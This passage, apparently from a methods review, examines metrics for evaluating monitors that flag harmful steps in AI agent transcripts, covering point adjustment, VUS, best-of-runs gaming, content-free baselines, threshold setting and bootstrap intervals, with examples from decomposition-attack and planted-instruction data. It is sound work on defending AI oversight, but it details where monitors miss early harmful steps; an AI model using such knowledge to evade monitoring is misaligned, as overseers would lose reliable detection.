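Gim and Min also object that a coverage requirement ignores timing. In one of their constructed examples, a single alert at the start of an anomaly scores 0.222 at K = 20. In another, a late alert that covers more of the anomaly scores 0.933. An operator who responds to the first alert would find the early one more useful, even though it scores lower.

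PA%K also refers to two different rules. When a detector flags too little of an anomaly to reach the K% threshold, Kim and colleagues still count the points it flagged correctly, but Yang and colleagues describe a version that discards them. The second version is harsher than ordinary F1 at high values of K, because a detector can flag most of an anomaly and get no credit for it.

### Rewarding early alerts

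Another repair is to adjust a stretch only if the detector flags one of its first k points. Otherwise, the entire stretch counts as missed, including any points flagged later. With k = 10, the random detector in the example succeeds 18% of the time instead of 87%. When it succeeds, its F1 is still 0.92, because precision is as inflated as before.

With a deadline, an alert one point late also scores the same as no alert. Sørbø and Ruocco describe a less strict variant that adjusts only the points after the first correct flag, so the detector loses credit in proportion to its delay.

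Gim and Min reduce the credit gradually. If the first correct flag comes t points after the start of the anomaly, the detector gets credit for a fraction d^t of the stretch. With one anomaly of length L and M false alarms, this gives

F1 = d^t × 2L / (2L + M).

Gim and Min suggest d = 0.9, adjusted for how much delay matters. At 0.9, an alert ten points late keeps only 35% of the credit. That may be right if every minute of an outage costs money, but it is harsh if the anomaly lasts for days. They acknowledge that the choice of d can be ambiguous.

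Under this rule, random scores again beat all three published detectors on SMAP (0.454 against at most 0.352). Gim and Min conclude that the detectors were too slow, but the rule may be partly responsible because it still inflates precision. In the 1,000-point example, a detector that flags 15% of the points at random would average about 0.38, twice the score for flagging every point.

The SWaT results are harder to interpret. The detector USAD has an adjusted F1 of 0.548, which is lower than its ordinary F1 of 0.739. Adjustment cannot lower F1 at a given threshold, so the two figures must come from different thresholds.

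### Counting incidents and points separately

Garg and colleagues address the inflated precision with a composite F-score. It is the harmonic mean of ordinary point-by-point precision and a recall defined as the share of anomalies in which the detector flagged at least one point. In the example, the random detector has a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.18. A detector that flags all 1,000 points gets the same score, so the random detector no longer ranks above it.

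Counting false alarms in points matters because counting them in stretches can reward a detector for flagging everything. Sørbø and Ruocco describe an alternative, the segment-wise F-score, which counts stretches for both precision and recall. Under this score, a detector that flags the entire series produces one long stretch that overlaps every anomaly, so it gets a perfect score.

The composite F-score ignores delay, so an alert on the last point of an anomaly scores the same as one on the first. Its precision still depends on how many anomalous points the detector flags. If two detectors find the same anomaly and raise two false alarms each, but one flags six anomalous points and the other flags one, their precision is 0.75 and 0.33 respectively, even though they cause the same number of wasted checks.

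### Volume under the surface

All these repairs need an alarm threshold, which volume-under-the-surface (VUS) measures avoid by using the scores directly. They add a buffer around each labelled anomaly, so a high score just outside the label gets partial credit. The evaluator draws a ROC or precision-recall curve for a given buffer length.

Because the right buffer length is uncertain, the evaluator computes a curve for every length from 0 to a maximum. These curves form a surface, and the score is the volume under it, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score is called VUS-ROC when it uses ROC curves and VUS-PR when it uses precision-recall curves.

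The evaluator still has to choose the maximum buffer length. *VUS* (2025) suggests basing it on expert knowledge, such as the usual length of an irregular heartbeat, or on the period of the series. Agent transcripts have no natural period, so the choice would be more arbitrary. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that every anomaly gets the same set of buffers, although a short anomaly may need less tolerance than a long one. It also notes that computing so many curves is slow.

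### What the formal study can and cannot settle

Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) checked 37 metrics, including point adjustment and most of its repairs, against nine formal properties. The deadline version satisfies only one of them. It fails even the most basic property, that finding an anomaly should score higher than missing it, presumably because an alert after the deadline earns no credit.

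Ordinary point adjustment and the composite F-score satisfy the same three properties. Under both, finding an anomaly scores higher than missing it, the position of false alarms within a normal stretch doesn't affect the score, and a false alarm lowers the score of an otherwise comparable prediction. The two metrics are equally good by these criteria, but in the 1,000-point example a random detector scores 0.92 with point adjustment and 0.18 with the composite F-score.

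The count cannot distinguish them because each property compares two predictions that differ in one respect, such as an earlier alert or an extra false alarm, and none concerns the score of a random detector. Wagner and colleagues also left out VUS and other metrics that use scores directly. The formal study therefore helps show what a metric rewards, but inflation needs a separate test.

### Picking the best of several runs

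Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, ran such a test in July 2026. The main data were 250 series from the UCR Anomaly Archive, each with one anomaly that typically covers 0.34% of the points. Lyu scored them with random noise, random walks, regularly spaced spikes and other detectors that had no information about the anomaly. Lyu counted a metric as inflated on a series if one of these detectors reached 90% of the best score among six real detectors.

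The results depend on how many random runs the evaluator can choose from. The table gives the share of series on which the best of those runs succeeded. Lyu calls a metric gameable if this share reaches 25%.

| Metric | 1 run | Best of 10 | Best of 41 | Runs needed to reach 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% | 3 |
| Three ROC-based measures, including VUS-ROC | 4–5% | 25–27% | 60–64% | 9 to 11 |
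| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% | not reached |
| PA%K, K = 20 | 1% | 4% | 7% | not reached |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% | not reached |

None of the replacement metrics could be gamed with one honest run, on these series or on five other benchmarks, so they fixed the original problem for anyone who reports a single run. But with the best of 41 runs, affiliation F1, which gives credit for flags near an anomaly, was inflated on 98% of the series, compared with about 76% for point adjustment.

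Affiliation F1 is vulnerable because a single random run typically scores 0.68. Lyu also shifted the true labels in time and found that a detector could miss by four times the length of the anomaly and still score close to the best real detector. For a six-step harmful span, that would be a miss of 24 steps.

ROC-based measures become inflated because they vary widely when a series has only one anomaly. Random scoring gets about 0.5 on average, but a lucky run can rank most of the anomaly near the top, and this is more likely to happen at least once with more runs. Precision-recall measures stay low because almost every high-scored point is a false alarm when anomalies are rare. VUS-ROC was inflated on 131 series where VUS-PR was not, and VUS-PR was never inflated on a series where VUS-ROC was not.

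Precision-recall measures can still be gamed on some data. On another benchmark, NAB, where anomalies typically cover 10% of a series, taking the best of 41 runs made VUS-PR and PA%K gameable too, with shares of 25% to 29%. On SMD, even affiliation F1 reached only 7%, because the real detectors were good enough that random runs rarely came close. The rarity of anomalies probably also explains why PA%K looks much safer in Lyu's main test than in Gim and Min's results. Flagging a fifth of all points lowers precision far more when 0.34% of them are anomalous than when 10% are.

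Transcripts are often short, so harmful steps make up a much larger share of them. In a 12-step transcript with one harmful step, a random ranking puts that step first one time in 12. The best of ten random rankings puts it first 58% of the time, which gives an area under the precision-recall curve of 1. Picking the best of several rankings can therefore inflate a precision-recall measure on short transcripts.

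Lyu's test also lets the adversary choose the best run separately for each series, which inflates the score far more than choosing one run for the whole benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 100 transcripts, each with 12 steps, one of them harmful. If an evaluator ran a random monitor ten times and reported the run with the best average, the within-transcript AUROC would be about 0.55. If the evaluator picked the best of the ten runs for each transcript, it would be about 0.94. Evaluators can easily select the best overall run without noticing, for example by trying ten prompts on the test data. Selecting a run for each transcript would be hard to defend, but choosing a different prompt or random seed for each small subset of a benchmark comes close to it.

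### Point adjustment in transcripts

Any rule that counts a whole harmful span as detected if the monitor flags one step in it is point adjustment, even if it has a different name. For example, an evaluator might divide each transcript into phases, mark a phase as detected if the monitor flagged any step in it, and then compute F1 over the steps.

In the mailbox transcript, monitor A flags steps 8 and 9 at a threshold of 7, and monitor B flags the whole harmful span, steps 4 to 9. Suppose a third monitor, C, flags steps 2, 6 and 11, so two of its three flags are wrong.

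| Scoring rule | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary F1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Point adjustment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| PA%K, K = 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Deadline: a flag at step 4 or 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Decaying credit, d = 0.9 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Composite F-score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Point adjustment gives A and B the same perfect score, although A missed four of the six harmful steps and raised its alarm only when the agent sent the invoices. It also gives monitor C 0.86. Decaying credit even ranks C above A, because C's one correct flag came two steps earlier and its false alarms lowered its score only slightly.

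Harmful spans in transcripts are far shorter than the anomalies in most of the time-series datasets, but they can cover a large share of the steps. A monitor that flagged three random steps of the mailbox transcript would average an adjusted F1 of 0.82 and an ordinary F1 of 0.33.

As with overlap scores, one long span can dominate the score when steps are pooled over a benchmark. The earlier example had one harmful span of 40 steps and nine of three steps. Suppose a monitor flags a single step of the long span, raises ten false alarms and finds nothing else. Point adjustment credits it with 40 correct flags, which gives a precision of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.68. The monitor found only one of the ten incidents, and 10 of its 11 flags were wrong, so its composite F-score is 0.10.

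The idea behind point adjustment is reasonable when a human reviewer needs only one alert and can trace the attack back from step 8. For that reviewer, A found the incident just as B did, and ordinary F1 scores A too low. This justifies counting the incident as found, but not counting steps 4 to 7 as correct flags, because A never flagged them. The defence also doesn't apply if the alarm has to stop the agent, since the delay then matters, or if someone has to undo every harmful step.

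Counting recall by incident and false alarms by step fixes the inflation. The composite F-score combines the two in one number, which keeps A and B equal and lowers C to 0.50. Like ordinary F1, it should be reported with the score for flagging every step, which is 0.67 here.

Reporting incidents found and ordinary steps flagged as two separate counts is clearer still. All three monitors found the one incident. A and B flagged none of the six ordinary steps, and C flagged two. Unlike precision, the count of flagged ordinary steps doesn't improve when a monitor flags more steps of an incident it has already found.

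## Choosing, checking and reporting the metrics

The ranking of monitors A and B depends on the metric, so an evaluator who picks the metric after seeing the scores can favor either one. It is better to choose the metric beforehand, based on how people will use the risk scores.

### Matching the metric to the use

| Use of the scores | Metric | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer opens k steps of each transcript | Hit@k, or recall at k if there are several harmful steps | The reviewer never sees the steps below rank k, so their order doesn't matter |
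| An alarm stops the agent | Timing of the first alarm at a fixed false-alarm rate | Nothing happens after the first alarm, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work |
| Reviewers share one queue of alerts | Pooled ranking | Steps from different transcripts compete for the same reviewers |
| Developers diagnose an incident | Distance to the earliest preventable step | They read outwards from the named step until they find the original mistake |
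| Someone redacts or undoes the harmful steps | Span overlap | A missed step leaves harm in place, and a wrongly flagged one destroys good work |

Pooled AUROC measures the whole ranking, but people working through a queue read only the top of it. They also need the precision of the alerts they will read, calculated at the rate of harm expected in use. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that if 1% of runs failed, only 6% of the alerts from their detector of failed runs would be correct.

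For an automatic stop, the false-alarm rate should be one the operator can tolerate. Pramod and colleagues chose a limit of 10% partly because stricter limits rule out most of their monitors. They tested three core monitors based on Gemma 4 on two kinds of attack, and at a limit of 2%, no threshold worked for five of the six pairings of monitor and attack. An operator who can tolerate only 2% therefore learns little from results at 10%.

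Overlap is the right measure for redaction because partial coverage leaves material behind. If someone used monitor A's two flags to redact the mailbox transcript, the text of the invoices would remain in step 6. Rolling back an agent also requires locating the onset accurately, which needs its own metric.

### Baselines that ignore content

Before concluding that a monitor's accuracy depends on the transcript's content, an evaluator should measure how accurate simple rules are without using that content. Useful rules are to pick a random step, the first step, the last step, the step at the most typical position for a harmful step, or the longest step. The longest-step rule tests whether a risk score may simply rise with the amount of text. In the mailbox transcript, it would probably pick step 6, which contains the invoices. Step 6 is wrong under both the first-commitment and the overt-action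 definitions, but it is only two steps from the correct step under each.

Always guessing the typical position of the harmful step can be surprisingly hard to beat. Naagarajan and Streif report that on the short runs of Who&When, always naming the second step is correct 26.0% of the time. The best method in the paper that introduced the benchmark reached 25.4%. Jin and colleagues report 45.4% for ReCast, which is well above this baseline. MASPrism's 33.9% is about 17 points above random guessing but only 8 above always naming the second step.

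A random baseline can be too weak for a monitor with a position prior, a built-in preference for steps at certain positions. *StepFinder* (2026), a trained model for failure attribution, uses a random choice among the agents' steps as its lower bound. But Do and colleagues describe its scoring head as having a position prior, so beating random choice doesn't show that the model has learned to recognise mistakes from their content.

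The exercise study by Chen, Yu and colleagues shows how much the design of a random baseline matters. They compared a hand-picked selection of joints with 1,000 random selections of the same size, and 14 of the random selections did at least as well. When the random selections also had to match the hand-picked one in structure, for example by including the trunk and the same number of left-right pairs, 145 did. For transcripts, a similarly matched baseline would pick positions at random, but choose each position as often as the labels fall on it.

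Evaluators should also choose the typical position separately for each kind of task. In the data of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, decisive errors tend to come late in coding runs and early in web-search and question-answering runs. If the same position rule were used for every kind of task, a monitor could beat it merely by recognising the kind of task.

The baseline's accuracy is also an estimate, and its uncertainty matters on small benchmarks. Naagarajan and Streif compared ten published Who&When results with the most accurate of three rules: always naming the first, middle or last step. Eight results convincingly beat that rule if its accuracy is treated as exact, but only six do once its sampling error is included.

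When a monitor does no better than these rules, the pipeline may be at fault. Pramod and colleagues ran one monitor on Qwen3.6 with the model's reasoning mode on. The reasoning used up the output limit before the model gave a score, and the software recorded the lowest score instead. AUROC was 0.500, compared with 0.967 when reasoning mode was off. The number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10, so the problem could be detected without labels. Pramod and colleagues suggest reporting this number beside AUROC.

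A monitor may also look for a different kind of step from the one the label marks. In the customer-service runs that Naagarajan and Streif studied, the labelled step was often the point where the agent gave up. When the prompt asked for the decisive step without explaining this convention, Mistral-Small-24B identified the labelled step in 41% of one set of runs and 5% of another. When the prompt explained the convention, those figures rose to 85% and 31%. Most of the apparent failure on the first set came from a mismatch in definitions, though always choosing the last step was still slightly more accurate on that set, at 88%.

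### Setting the threshold on other transcripts

Choosing thresholds on the test data makes a monitor look better than it will be in use. To measure the difference, Pramod and colleagues set aside a tenth of the safe transcripts and took the highest risk score in each. They set the threshold at the 90th percentile of these scores, so that about 10% of safe transcripts should raise an alarm. They repeated this with 500 random splits of the data.

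On decomposition attacks, the window credit of ten monitors based on Gemma 4 was on average 0.124 lower than with their best thresholds on the test data, with losses from 0.008 to 0.234. The credit of the monitor that rates actions in context dropped from 0.43 to 0.26 and fell below that of the monitor that rates single messages without context, which hardly changed. On planted instructions, the average loss was below 0.01.

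Overfitting is only part of this loss. The best threshold on the test data maximises window credit, while the percentile rule only fixes a target false-alarm rate. An evaluator who also set aside some labelled unsafe transcripts could choose a threshold based on when it raises alarms, and would probably recover part of the loss.

The set of safe transcripts used for the threshold should also be large. For decomposition attacks it had 58 transcripts, so the 90th percentile depended on the six or so with the highest scores. In one division of the data, the actual false-alarm rate on the remaining safe transcripts was 13.0% for one monitor and 1.3% for another, although both were meant to be at 10%. If no scores are tied, the actual rate has a standard deviation of about

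√(0.1 × 0.9 / n),

where n is the number of safe transcripts used to set the threshold. This is 3.9 percentage points for 58 transcripts and 1.3 for 500. Results should therefore state the false-alarm rate that the monitor actually had, as well as the intended one.

### Counting the transcripts without an alarm

Some metrics, such as the mean distance from the onset and the early intervention rate, leave out unsafe transcripts where the monitor raised no alarm. This makes a monitor that rarely raises alarms look better than it is. The effect was large for two of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues ran on Qwen3.6.

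| Decomposition attacks | Quotes suspicious passages, then scores them | Rates the current action in context |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe transcripts with an alarm | 54.2% | 94.2% |
| First alarm in the harm window, out of all unsafe transcripts | 37.5% | 39.5% |
| First alarm in the harm window, out of those with an alarm | 69% | 42% |
| First alarm before or in the window, out of all unsafe transcripts | 51.3% | 93.6% |
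| Safe transcripts with an alarm | 1.3% | 8.8% |

The first monitor looks far better at timing on detected transcripts alone, but across all unsafe transcripts it places slightly fewer alarms in the window than the second monitor and misses nearly half of the attacks. Its low false-alarm rate shows that its threshold happened to be strict. A fair comparison would set both monitors to the same false-alarm rate and use all unsafe transcripts as the denominator. The figure for detected transcripts is still a useful supplement if the detection rate appears next to it.

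### Reporting safe transcripts separately

A score that combines safe and unsafe runs can make a difference in false alarms look like a difference in localisation. This happens with the F1 scores that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report. Their auditor led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 20 points on F1, but by only 5.5 points on step accuracy over the unsafe runs (59.5% against 54.0%). They also plot this accuracy against the false-alarm rate on safe runs, so readers can see the two separately.

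It also helps to report false-alarm rates separately for different kinds of safe transcript. Transcripts in which the agent resists an attack or refuses a harmful request are harder to judge than ordinary tasks, because they contain suspicious text but no harmful action. Pramod and colleagues tested copies of harmful transcripts that end in a refusal. With most models, the monitor that rates the intent of the whole conversation raised an alarm on 82% to 99% of these copies. It usually scored the refusal message between 8 and 9.3 out of 10, apparently because the agent's explanation of why a request looks like fraud confirms the suspicion about the user. A single false-alarm rate over all safe transcripts would depend mainly on how many of these copies the benchmark contained.

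### Confidence intervals from whole transcripts

A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for almost any metric. The evaluator draws N transcripts at random, with replacement, from a benchmark of N, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator then computes the metric on this sample. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the 95% confidence interval.

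The draws should consist of whole transcripts because the steps of one run are not independent. They share a task, an agent and often a general level of risk scores, and each step responds to the ones before it. A single error about the task may cause a monitor to wrongly flag ten steps in a row. Drawing single steps would also break up the transcripts, so the first alarm and the rank of the true step would no longer be meaningful.

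A standard formula shows how much the dependence matters for an average over steps, such as the share of ordinary steps that a monitor flags. If any two steps of a transcript have a correlation of ρ, then m steps from that transcript carry as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent steps. With 12 steps and a correlation of 0.3, this is 2.8. A benchmark of 100 such transcripts has 1,200 steps but only about 280 steps' worth of information, and an interval that treated all 1,200 as independent would be about half as wide as it should be.

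Chen, Yu and colleagues had 1,057 repetitions of physical exercises but only ten people, so they resampled people. For one classifier, selecting joints raised the within-person AUROC by 0.020, with an interval from −0.068 to 0.102. Ten people are too few to show whether this gain is real, even with so many repetitions.

Pramod and colleagues resample transcripts 2,000 times and choose the best threshold again each time, so the interval includes the uncertainty of that choice. The monitor that rates actions in context has a window credit of 0.433, with an interval from 0.404 to 0.464. They use the same draws for every monitor, so they can estimate differences between monitors more precisely than they could from the separate intervals.

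Their intervals may still be slightly too narrow. Each harmful goal in the decomposition data appears in two transcripts, one with the plain attack and one with benign requests in between, and the bootstrap resamples the two sets separately. Transcripts that share a goal probably tend to succeed or fail together, so it would be safer to resample goals and keep both transcripts for each. The same reasoning applies to splitting data for training and testing, where Zhang, Zhu and colleagues keep a safe run and the unsafe versions made from it on the same side.

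With small benchmarks, it also helps to count the transcripts that only one of two methods gets right. On the 58 long runs of Who&When, Naagarajan and Streif found that a simple text-based method was correct 17% of the time, and always naming the last step was correct 12% of the time. Only three runs had one method right and the other wrong, and the text-based method was right on all three. If each method had been equally likely to be the right one on each of those runs, this would happen by chance one time in eight.

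### Results by length and number of harmful steps

An overall score can hide a large difference in accuracy between short and long transcripts. Naagarajan and Streif had GPT-4o name the decisive step in 39 failed runs of an airline-booking agent. Its overall accuracy was 33%, but it was right on all seven runs of at most five steps and on six of the 32 longer ones. On the longer runs, GPT-4o chose one of the first two steps 18 times, although the labelled step was usually near the end.

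A report should break down results by the number of harmful steps, because this number also changes the chance level. In TRAIL, a set of 143 agent runs with errors marked by people, 81% of the runs contain more than one error, and the average is four. A benchmark that keeps only one label for such a run may count a monitor as wrong for naming another real error. Separate results for transcripts with one, two or three, and more than three harmful steps would show whether this is happening.

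### Monitors A and B side by side

The table gives the results for the mailbox transcript. The first alarm, F1 and point-adjusted F1 use a threshold of 7, and the last column shows what a rule without access to the content would score.

| Metric | Monitor A | Monitor B | Rule that ignores content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit@1, first commitment (step 4) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.08, random scores |
| Hit@1, overt action (step 8) | 1 | 0.17 | 0.08, random scores |
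| Hit@3, either step | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25, random scores |
| AUROC, step 4 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.73, earlier steps score higher |
| AUROC, step 8 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.64, later steps score higher |
| AUROC, steps 4 to 9 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.50, random scores |
| First alarm, distance from step 4 | +4 | 0 | +2, always step 6 |
| First alarm, distance from step 8 | 0 | −4 | −2, always step 6 |
| First alarm in the harm window | yes | yes | 42% of the time, random step |
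| F1 over the harmful span | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67, every step flagged |
| Point-adjusted F1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82, three random steps |

Monitor A is better for a reviewer who opens three steps, because its three highest-scored steps include both candidate onsets. It also locates the overt action exactly. B has a better hit rate only for Hit@1 on the first commitment. All of B's hit rates depend on how its six tied steps are ordered, so a finer scoring scale could change them even if B assessed the steps in the same way.

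Monitor B is better for redaction, since it flags the whole harmful span and nothing else. It is also better for diagnosis and for stopping the agent early, because its first alarm is on the first commitment. Neither window credit nor point adjustment distinguishes between the monitors.

A single unsafe transcript is not enough to tell which monitor would do better in a shared queue or how often either would stop a safe agent. B is more worrying here because it gives a 5 to the step where the planted text arrives, before the agent has done anything wrong. It might therefore also give high scores to safe transcripts in which the agent ignores such text.

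### What to report

Another team can recompute a localisation result if the report states:

- the version of the data, what counts as a step, which steps are candidates, and how many transcripts are safe and unsafe
- the definition of the onset or span, who labelled it, how well the labellers agreed, and whether the monitor's prompt contained the same definition
- the monitor's model and prompt, the number of samples per score, and whether it could read later steps or tool output
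- the rule for ties, the width of any window, the treatment of transcripts without an alarm, and the weights used in averaging
- how and on which transcripts the evaluator set the threshold, and the false-alarm rate that resulted
- the baselines that ignore content, and the unit that the evaluator resampled for the confidence intervals
- where to find the risk score and label of every step, including those of safe transcripts.
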